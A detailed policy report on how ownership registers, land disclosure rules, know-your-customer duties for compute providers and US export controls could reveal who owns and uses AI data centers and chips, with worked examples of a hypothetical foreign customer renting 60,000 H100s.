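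New York's LLC Transparency Act went further than the federal law in another way, by requiring exempt companies to file a statement, under penalty of perjury, that they were exempt. The statement wouldn't have revealed Meta's name, but it would have shown an investigator that a shell was claiming an exemption.

Neither change would identify the client of an independent front company. The middleman really does own the company, so an accurate ownership chart ends with him. To identify the client, a rule would have to require the company to disclose on whose behalf it is buying the land.

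Beneficial ownership is the right thing to ask about for the chip-rental firm, because an export official needs to know who is at the end of the ownership chain. But the register entry would not show who rents the chips. If five partners each held 20%, they would all fall below the ownership threshold, and the entry would list only the people who run the company.

### The retreat from the Act

On December 3, 2024, four weeks before the main deadline and before most companies had filed, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. A second Texas judge suspended the reporting rule in January. The government got both orders lifted by February 18, 2025. Two weeks later, under a new administration, Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or US companies.

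FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), followed on March 26 and exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered in a US state still had to report, but they could leave out any owners who were US persons. The Act allowed the Treasury secretary to add the exemption because the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security agreed with him that reports from the exempted companies would not serve the public interest or be "highly useful" to law enforcement and national security agencies.

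Treasury's main argument for the exemption was cost. FinCEN had estimated that first reports would take $21.7 billion of labor in the first year, or about $670 for each of the roughly 32.6 million companies it expected to file. Most of them were small, legitimate businesses, and the SBA Office of Advocacy (2025), which represents small businesses within the federal government, praised the exemption for sparing them. The argument is much weaker for data centers. At the same cost per company, a rule covering 3,000 data center entities would cost about $2 million in total.

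Transparency International US (2025), an anti-corruption group, objected that Treasury had used a narrow power to nullify the law. The Act expressly covers domestic companies, and exempting all of them leaves very little of the law in effect. GAO's May 2026 audit reported that FinCEN now expected about 20,000 companies to comply in the first year, so the rule had exempted more than 99% of the companies previously covered. GAO also found that the notice for the interim rule included no analysis to support the claim that domestic reports would not be highly useful.

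The remaining rule exempts companies formed in the United States, and foreigners can generally form one as easily as residents can. The chip-rental LLC in Delaware is therefore exempt even though its controlling owner lives abroad. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* points out that a company already registered as foreign can also avoid the rule by moving its US operations into a new US subsidiary. Treasury's 2024 assessment of weapons proliferation found that some foreign governments had used US shell companies to finance proliferation, according to GAO. Treasury nonetheless says the remaining rule covers the main danger, because foreign shell companies often serve people in sanctioned countries.

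GAO recommended that Treasury identify ways to close the gap. FinCEN disagreed, saying that banks' checks on their customers already reduce the risk. GAO answered that some transactions don't go through a bank or other institution required to do these checks. The bank rule also doesn't require anyone to collect owners' names when a company is formed, which is when the people behind a shell company assembling land may most want to stay anonymous.

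Treasury made the exemption permanent on August 11, 2026. It also announced that FinCEN would delete what US persons had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule relieved millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. Critics told Treasury that the narrower rule went against what Congress intended, and Treasury replied that the Act calls for a "balancing test" between useful information and the burden of collecting it (Thomson Reuters, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). Scott Greytak of Transparency International US called the result "a blueprint" for criminals who want to use anonymous companies (Rubenfeld, *US beneficial ownership disclosure rule condemned by lawmakers, campaigners*,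 2026).

Twenty-one state attorneys general sued on October 27 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion of records, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027. According to *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, domestic reporting could return if the states win, but it's unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting records. If it has, a win might restore the duty to file but not the deleted data.

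More than two dozen Republican attorneys general from other states took the opposite side, telling the Supreme Court in June that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). The National Small Business Association asked the justices to strike down the Act so that no later administration could revive domestic reporting. On the first day of its new term, the Court declined to hear the challenges, as MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reported. The Act therefore still stands, and a future Treasury could try to apply it to US companies again.

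Two bills in Congress would prevent that. The Senate bill, *S. 4419* (2026), would limit reporting to companies formed abroad and give FinCEN 90 days to delete US persons' information. A similar House bill, H.R. 425, passed the Financial Services Committee by 26 votes to 25, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *U.S. Bill Would Limit Beneficial Ownership Disclosure*. Supporters say it would protect Americans' financial privacy. Transparency International US and the FACT Coalition estimate that only about 12,000 companies would still have to report.

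State filings don't fill the gap. GAO found that 30 states require an LLC to give the names and addresses of its owners, called members, or of its managers. Delaware requires neither. Kansas requires LLCs to list every member with at least 5% of the company's capital, which could reveal a corporate parent, but that member might be another shell company. New York's law uses the federal law's definitions, so after the interim rule it applies only to LLCs formed abroad.

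These changes made very little difference for a hyperscaler's wholly owned shell company, because it was exempt from the start. The biggest loss is coverage of chip-rental firms, where the register worked best.

### Rules that follow the land

A register can also be tied to property. The United Kingdom's Register of Overseas Entities, which opened in August 2022, requires a foreign company to identify its beneficial owners before it can register as the owner of British land. In England and Wales the rule also covers leases of more than seven years, so it can apply to a foreign tenant that leases a whole data center for that long. Holding more than 25% of the shares or votes usually makes someone a beneficial owner, and there are separate tests for control.

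The British register is public, and it can list a company as a beneficial owner if that company is subject to its own disclosure rules. A Delaware shell owned by a listed American company might therefore have to name its parent to buy a site near London, although the original US Act would have let it buy one in Ohio without filing anything. A buyer can still negotiate and sign options before it registers as the owner, so the argument about land prices mostly still holds. Shells formed in Britain report to the ordinary company register instead.

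The American land rule is narrower. The Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act of 1978 requires foreign investors to report their interests in US farmland to the Department of Agriculture within 90 days. In June 2026 the department proposed a major expansion. National Law Review's *Proposed USDA Rules Could Expand Reporting Requirements for Data Center Projects* (2026) explains how it would affect data centers:

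- Land would count as agricultural if anyone had used it for farming, ranching or forestry in the previous five years, even after a county rezoned it.
- A US property developer would have to identify upstream foreign investors, with a threshold of 10%.
- The duty would extend to leases of a year or more and, for the first time, to easements and rights of way, including those for a site's power lines and water pipes.
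- Penalties could reach 25% of the property's market value.

The department planned for the new rules to take effect in December 2026. Its homeland security office would run the program and compare the land records with records from the bodies that review foreign investment for national security risks.

A threshold of 10% instead of 25% makes a big difference in a joint venture. If a fund owns half of a data center, an investor needs half of the fund to hold 25% of the venture, but only a fifth of the fund to hold 10%. Large foreign investors are much more likely to own a fifth of a fund than half of it. The rule can also cover corporate parents. For example, SB Energy would probably have to report the interest of its Japanese parent, SoftBank, in its Stargate site in Texas if anyone had recently farmed or ranched the land.

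The proposal would do little to reveal domestic owners. A shell company owned by Amazon could buy a farm in Kentucky without reporting anything, provided no foreign investor held 10% of Amazon. Land rules are also better at showing who has invested in a site than who uses it. A foreign-controlled company that rented chips in someone else's building would have no land to report.

### Whether registers change anything

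The best American evidence comes from housing. Starting in 2016, FinCEN ordered title insurers in certain areas, at first Manhattan and Miami-Dade County, to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. The insurers reported the names to FinCEN, which did not make them public. If many of these buyers had wanted anonymity, the orders should have driven some of them away.

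In *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (2018), Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala found that cash purchases by companies fell by about 70% after the orders began. But in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property* (2022), Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi studied the orders as they spread to more places and found little or no effect on company purchases. They suggested that buyers may not have expected anyone to check compliance or enforce the orders.

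The later result is more reliable because it covers more places and a longer period. It suggests that a filing duty alone can't be counted on to keep out a buyer who is willing to lie. The information may still be useful, because investigators can use a name even when the duty to give it deters nobody, and a county that wants to know who really owns a data center isn't trying to deter the purchase.

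Britain's register had a different problem. Owners could follow its rules and still reveal little. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani et al., 2023) found that the public couldn't see essential information about the beneficial owners of 71% of properties held through overseas companies. Trusts were a major reason, because a company could name a trustee while the details of the person for whom the trustee held the property stayed hidden from the public. Britain has since let people apply to see some of the trust information.

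A trustee in the British register and the middleman in an Arkansas front company may both be correct answers to the question on the form, but neither is the person or company the public wants to know about.

### Privacy

Publishing a register raises privacy concerns because its entries identify individuals. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that opened member states' registers to the public. The court held that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and the protection of personal data, and that the EU hadn't shown such access was strictly necessary. The court accepted that journalists and groups working against money laundering could have a legitimate interest in the information, and the EU has since given them a legal right of access.

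New York had a similar dispute over its law, which originally called for a public database of LLC owners. After objections about privacy and security, the state restricted the database mostly to government agencies and law enforcement. California considered a middle course in a bill that didn't pass. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the bill would have made the owners of corporations public but let them give a business address, and it wouldn't have required a date of birth or an identity document.

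These privacy concerns are reasonable for the owner of a small chip-rental firm, whose home address a neighbor or a criminal could misuse. They don't apply to a register entry stating that Google owns an LLC, because Google has no home address or date of birth to protect. A government could publish a register of corporate parents and keep a confidential register of individuals, open only to export officials and investigators.

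## Know-your-customer duties for compute providers

An ownership register depends on companies filing accurate information about themselves. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules instead require the seller to identify its customers. A compute provider is well placed to do this because it has a contract with each customer, sends them bills and can cut off their access. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. The US Commerce Department drafted a similar rule for cloud companies in 2024 but does not appear to have finished it.

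### What banks do

American banks have to identify their customers and the beneficial owners behind them, assess each customer's risk, look more closely at the risky ones, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. FinCEN, the bureau that ran the ownership register, enforces these duties. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two AI policy researchers, adapted this model to computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) and also looked at what went wrong with it in banking.

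From 1972 to 1985 regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules, and few banks followed them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers split large sums across several days or accounts, a trick called structuring. The system is also expensive. Fighting financial crime cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

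Compute is easier to police than money in that very few customers need enough of it to train a frontier model. It is harder to monitor, though, because a provider can see that its chips are busy but usually not what they are computing, whereas a bank can see money moving between accounts.

Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in US export controls, which in 2023 restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the rental of the same chips over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on renting, partly because rented compute is easier to control than exported hardware. A provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, but nobody can take back a chip that has been shipped.

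### Egan and Heim's proposal

The scheme would cover customers once their total use reached a threshold number of operations, initially about what it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the threshold would have covered only a handful of customers. Providers could calculate the total from their billing records by multiplying the hours a customer rented by the speed of the chips. The government would lower the threshold if training became more efficient, and could raise it if society got better at handling the risks.

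A provider usually knows in advance that a customer will cross such a threshold, because customers who order thousands of chips talk to the sales team first. For customers whose use builds up gradually, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Total use is only a rough guide to the size of any one model, since developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. This imprecision hardly matters here, because a customer that crosses the threshold without training a large model faces, at worst, an identity check.

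The provider would then identify the customer by collecting proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and personal details of every beneficial owner, using the federal register's tests for who counts as one. It would also ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it, and check the answers against government records. Egan and Heim expected the new federal register to make it harder to hide behind shell companies. But Treasury has since exempted domestic companies, so the register has been little help in checking a Delaware LLC's answers.

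After accepting a customer, the provider would watch for use that didn't match the customer's stated purpose. For example, a customer might claim to be running a finished model when its pattern of use looked more like training. Providers would also share some information with each other to catch structuring, in which a customer splits its compute use among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold.

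Reports to the government would cover only customers that fit a high-risk profile. The possible warning signs include:

- a place on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply
- owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than today's leading models typically need

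The government could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. It could fine providers that break the rules and reward employees who report violations, as it does in banking.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the technical side of these duties. It gave compute providers four roles: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and cutting off customers that break the rules. Heim and his colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what information the providers already had.

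| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | Partly, with the same drawback |
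| Code, training data, model settings | Normally no | The provider doesn't see it to begin with |

A compute provider's most reliable information about a customer is the number of chips it rented, which the provider knows almost exactly. The customer's identity is the least reliable, because the customer could be lying about its name.

A provider can't normally read the workload, meaning the program the chips run, but large training runs have a recognizable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips stay steadily busy for weeks, exchange data with each other in regular ways and send little to the outside internet. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, software could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

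Heim and colleagues warned that the result may not carry over to commercial data centers, where programs and hardware vary more and some customers will try to hide their workloads. A 5% error rate could also be too high. If a provider ran 1,000 large workloads and ten of them were frontier training runs, wrongly flagging 5% of the rest would produce about 50 false alarms, five for every real case. The provider would need to ask flagged customers for an explanation before reporting them.

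Customers could one day prove facts about their workloads without revealing their code. Some modern chips have a sealed area that can confirm what ran inside it, so a customer might show that it had run a particular safety test. Nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer duties for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 was about foreign hackers who rent American servers. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

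The draft was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme in that its identity checks had no size threshold, so they would have covered even a foreigner on a free trial. But it required verification only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, while Egan and Heim's scheme would also have covered large American customers.

Each provider would collect a customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses, and the same details for its beneficial owners. If all of them were US persons, the provider would have no further duties. Otherwise it would have to verify their identities, through documents or other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. It could refuse, restrict or close an account if it couldn't verify those identities. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought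 checking them would be unduly burdensome.

Resellers buy capacity from a compute provider and sell it on. Under the draft, an American reseller would have counted as a provider and owed the same duties. American providers would have been responsible for their foreign resellers, and could have done business only with those that ran an equivalent identification program. If a provider knew that a foreign reseller hadn't fixed a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

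The AI provision required a provider to report any deal with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately, and Biden's order used 10^26 operations as its starting threshold. The provider had to report within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it, and a provider that deliberately avoided learning the facts was treated as knowing them. The report had to identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of operations, give start and end dates, and describe how the customer protected the trained model from theft.

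Commerce could also restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons or by anyone in a particular country, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the department had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later.

The rule doesn't appear to have taken effect. AGORA, an archive of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since. Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the reseller checks and training reports, but not the 2021 order's instruction to check identities. Some providers now have a narrower reason to investigate customers, because an export rule that took effect in November 2026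 depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Renting 60,000 chips through a reseller

Suppose an unknown company registered outside the United States wants to train a large model. It goes to a foreign reseller, which rents 60,000 H100s from an American compute provider for 90 days. According to Heim and colleagues, that is about what a customer would need to reach 10^26 operations if the chips ran at 34% of their rated speed. At $2 per chip per hour, the order would cost about $259 million.

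Without a KYC rule, the provider would know the reseller, which holds the account and pays the bill. It might never hear of Larkspur.

Under the 2024 draft, the reseller would have to ask Larkspur for its details and those of its owners. If one person owned 60% of the company, the reseller would record and verify that person's name. But Larkspur might be a subsidiary of a large listed company with widely dispersed shareholders. Because the draft defined a beneficial owner as an individual, the reseller might then record only a manager with substantial control and omit the parent company. The federal ownership register had the same problem. A reseller that also looked into the source of the $259 million would be more likely to find the parent.

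Once the chips are running, the provider can see that the reseller's account is using 60,000 of them around the clock. It can calculate an upper limit on the amount of computing from the hours alone by assuming the chips ran at full speed. This limit is loose, because the chips would perform almost three times as many operations at full speed as at 34% of it. Measuring how busy the chips are would give a much closer figure.

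Neither figure shows what Larkspur is doing, because the same 60,000 chips could be training one large model or ten smaller ones, or answering questions from millions of users. The provider could compare the pattern of use with known training runs and ask the reseller what its customer had declared. If both pointed to a large training run, the reseller would report it to the provider within 15 days, and the provider would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the deal. Commerce would then have a name, an owner and an estimate of the compute, but not the code or the training data.

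The reseller is the weakest point in this process. It does the identity check but also wants the sale, and it may be in a country where American investigators have little power. The provider's only real leverage is to stop supplying the chips.

Larkspur could also try structuring, which would mean training for 30 days with one provider, then moving the partly trained model to a second and a third, so that each sees only a third of the total. Heim and colleagues propose measuring the speed of computation as well as the quantity. A customer using 60,000 chips at once is computing fast enough to cross the threshold in three months, even if it leaves after one. Using three providers at the same time would be harder for Larkspur, because training works best on a single cluster with fast connections between the chips.

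Providers could catch more of this by sharing information, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim recommended official guidance on the question. They noted that US antitrust agencies had already said companies could share information about cyber threats.

Finally, Larkspur could pay an American to set up a company and rent the chips in its place. The draft would have covered this arrangement, because it applied to deals made on behalf of a foreign person. But a provider that believed the American was the real owner would have had no duty to look further.

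### What facility ownership data adds

Suppose the government also had a complete and accurate register of who owns and leases every AI data center. For the building with Larkspur's chips, the register might list a joint venture as the owner and the compute provider as the tenant. It would not list the reseller or Larkspur, because neither owns or leases any part of the building. Ownership data can't replace KYC checks, but it could help a regulator supervise the companies that carry them out.

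A regulator would first need to know which companies the duty covers. In 2024 Commerce estimated that its rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the department thought most didn't resell cloud computing. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, only a minority of which held AI chips. A list of the companies that lease AI data centers and own the chips would be a much better starting point.

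Knowing who owns a data center would often not reveal which company has to check customers or report training runs. In one Bureau of Industry and Security example, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer in a third company's facility. The American company, not the facility's owner, has to report the training run. At Abilene, the know-your-customer (KYC) duty would fall on Oracle, not on Crusoe or Blue Owl's funds.

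Biden's order was more direct, requiring companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster that had fast networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold was about 100,000 chips. A cluster the size of the one Larkspur rented would have been too small to report, although it could perform 10^26 operations in three months.

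Ownership data could also show that a provider and its customer have the same parent. Heim and colleagues thought that such companies had unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from fast progress in AI. They wanted extra outside scrutiny in these cases and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. The data would be more useful for a small chip-rental firm whose owner also controls an obscure AI developer than for Google, whose ownership of Google DeepMind is already well known.

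Companies with different owners can still have a common interest. Oracle's chips at Abilene are there to serve OpenAI, so Oracle would have a lot to lose if it had to cut OpenAI off. A register of owners would show the two as unrelated. To find this kind of conflict of interest, a regulator would have to ask providers how much of their revenue comes from each large customer.

The biggest gap in know-your-customer checks is that some AI developers, or their parent companies, own the chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use chips from their own corporate groups, which leaves no outside provider to check the customer. Epoch AI estimates that these three accounted for about half of the compute at the five leading developers at the end of 2025.

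The 2024 draft covered only computing services that a company offers to customers. Egan and Heim left in-house compute as an open question. Heim and colleagues were firmer, arguing that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. Extending KYC to in-house compute wouldn't achieve much, though, because the company would be verifying its own identity. Companies that use their own compute would need to report their training runs directly to the government, and someone independent would have to check the reports. Heim and colleagues suggested spot checks and a registry of chip sales for supervising compute providers, and both could work for in-house compute too.

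Ownership data would help only with AI developers that nobody knows about. Such a developer could buy 20,000 chips and put them in a hall it rents from a property company. The landlord supplies power and cooling, but it isn't a compute provider and has no reason to ask what the chips are for. A register that listed only the building's owner would give the landlord's name, so a regulator could find the AI developer only if the register also listed the tenant and the chip owner.

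### Cost, privacy and customers moving abroad

Companies that commented on the planned rule worried about its cost. Commerce estimated the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a wide range mainly because the department didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. It assumed 20 minutes of work for each new account and no more than 1,000 such accounts per firm each year, which looks far too low for a company like Amazon.

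Cost is a good argument against checking every foreigner who rents a server, but a weak one against checking the largest customers. Even if the provider and the reseller spent $100,000 investigating Larkspur, that would be about 0.04% of the order's value. Egan and Heim also argued that the companies affected would be among those best able to pay.

The privacy objection also depends on who has to be checked. Heim and colleagues pointed out that European data protection law protects people much more than companies, and that a provider can measure a customer's compute use without reading its data. These points answer the objection well for billing records and chip counts, but not fully, because KYC files would still contain the names and addresses of individual owners.

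Foreign customers may be more worried about the American government than about their provider. In 2022 the government used surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Europe's top court has also struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some of the information with the American government. Allies would probably accept this more easily, but the American government would learn less, and more slowly.

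Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to companies based elsewhere. Egan and Heim accepted that this could happen over time if the United States acted alone, especially among customers who value privacy highly. Heim and colleagues added that it could push malicious actors and risky projects into countries with less scrutiny. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, and thought the United States could eventually withhold chips from those that refused. Heim and colleagues cautioned that this threat could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the United States and its allies made the best chips.

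For now, a customer that needs 60,000 chips has few providers to choose from, because American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. Smaller customers have more choice, which is another reason to limit the checks to very large orders.

Larkspur might even have avoided any check by renting from a foreign subsidiary of its American provider. The 2024 draft didn't count American companies' foreign subsidiaries as US providers. A subsidiary that resold its parent's services might have been covered as a foreign reseller, but one that rented out chips from its own data center abroad could have fallen outside the rule.

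## Export rules that turn on a customer's parent company

The 2024 cloud proposal would have covered foreign customers from every country. US export controls are narrower, but they are in force. A company that ships advanced AI chips abroad, or runs a data center there, now has to find out where its customers' ultimate parent companies are headquartered, because that location can determine whether a deal needs a government license.

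The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that drafted the cloud proposal, issues the licenses. Its strictest chip rules apply to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Of these places, China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, matters by far the most because it has a large AI industry.

### From the buyer to its parent

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell some AI chips to China. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The other conditions include checks on the buyer's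 own customers and a list of remote users, so BIS wanted to know who would use the chips even when the buyer was openly Chinese.

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad, whose name and address may not reveal its parent. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that advanced chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell models need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the buyer is.

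Accounts differ on whether this was new. Tech Times described an 18-month gap in enforcement that may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licenses, while Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. The confusion probably goes back to May 2025, when BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule had restated some of BIS's older guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that after the announcement it was unclear which parts still applied.

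### The affiliates rule

The affiliates rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, depends on the size of shareholdings, whereas a headquarters test depends only on the company at the top of the ownership chain. The rule extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and some other US blacklists to any company they own at least half of, directly or indirectly. Before the rule, BIS had to list a subsidiary by name to restrict it.

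The rule adds together the stakes of different listed companies. If two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a server business in Singapore, the rule covers that business even though neither holds a majority, but it wouldn't if they owned 30% and 19%. An exporter that finds a customer has a listed owner must determine the size of the owner's stake or apply for a license.

This test and the headquarters test cover different companies. A Malaysian subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company has a Chinese parent, but the affiliates rule doesn't apply to it. The Singapore business with two listed minority owners may have no Chinese parent.

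The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was to last until November 9, 2026, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The rule should then have resumed automatically unless BIS extended the suspension, and it is unclear whether BIS did.

### Controls on renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip without a license could usually rent one abroad. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

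The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, closes much of this gap. It controls the chips by their end use, without redefining remote access as an export. A company needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant amount of compute to customers with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an embargoed country. The requirement covers exports, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within one. The bureau reviews applications case by case. Wiley therefore thinks the rule substantially narrows the 2009 position without overturning it.

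Because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, it seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States. Suppose Larkspur, the unknown company that rented 60,000 H100s in the earlier example, has a Chinese parent. The deal needs a license if the chips are in Malaysia, but probably not if they are in Virginia. The 2024 proposal that would have required a provider to identify Larkspur isn't in force.

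In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. For example, an exporter that hears a Malaysian data center's main tenant is "a large Asian internet company" would probably have to ask which one.

The rule also covers changes of use. A data center in Thailand might buy 5,000 chips for local customers and a year later rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. The chips haven't moved, but the data center's owner or operator now needs a license. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

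Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license; applying for one isn't enough. Those that continue serving them without a license "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that will want the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs.

One exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it doesn't think they pose the same security threat. A Chinese social media company could rent a very large number of chips for its recommendations without a license. The same chips can train a language model, and compute providers normally can't see their customers' code, so they may have to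 rely on the customer's word about how the chips are used.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the deal. This exemption gives buyers a reason to claim an American parent.

| Rule | Whose ownership counts | Test | Status |
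|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 guidance | The chip buyer's | Ultimate parent based in China | In force |
| Affiliates rule | The buyer's, and that of other foreign parties to the deal | Listed companies together own at least 50% | Suspension due to end November 9, 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | That of customers who rent the chips | Headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, above 12,000,000 TPP | In force since November 19, 2026 |
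| Five-country rule | The chip buyer's | License needed unless the ultimate parent is American | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The remote-access rule is the only one of the four that applies to a data center's users as well as the owners of its chips.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

BIS treats compute as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Renting that many would cost about $13 million a year at $2 per chip per hour.

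If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, 760 of them would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would take about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit operations, so training entirely in 8-bit would cut the time to a little over five years, which is still far too slow to keep up with the frontier.

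So a customer just under the limit couldn't train a frontier model from scratch. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes much less compute. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was looser on small purchases. It would have let a single buyer import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) under one license exception, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

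A low limit also makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting an order. To rent 60,000 H100s in batches below the limit, Larkspur would need about 80 data centers. Training one model across all of them would require connecting them, and the rule adds together the compute at "linked data centers", meaning networked facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The rule is therefore most likely to catch the kind of splitting that would be useful for training.

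How to count several customers is less clear. Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each are far below the limit separately but above it together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping compute for customers from embargoed countries separate from the rest, and it lists the threshold and the method of adding up compute among the main issues for industry comments. If BIS adds the customers together, Larkspur would gain nothing by renting through ten subsidiaries unless it hid their shared Chinese parent.

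### Tracing the owners

BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on their customers and look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or an embargoed country. This is much broader than the test for a license. A Singapore company with a 10% Chinese investor may have no Chinese parent, but these businesses are still supposed to find the investor. The wider search can be useful because a minority stake may be the only visible sign of a hidden parent.

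The hardest part is likely to be getting the information to the exporter. A chip exporter may sell to a server maker, which sells to a data center, which rents to a reseller. The exporter needs to know about the reseller's customers, who are four steps away. Each company in between has commercial reasons not to share its customer list. In effect, BIS has made a know-your-customer check a condition of getting chips, but only for data centers abroad and only to find links to particular countries.

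*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the industry had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, only four weeks before existing data centers need their licenses. Morrison Foerster also objects to BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely, calling them "significant but contestable". A provider that relied on the 2009 advice would reasonably worry about being punished for doing so.

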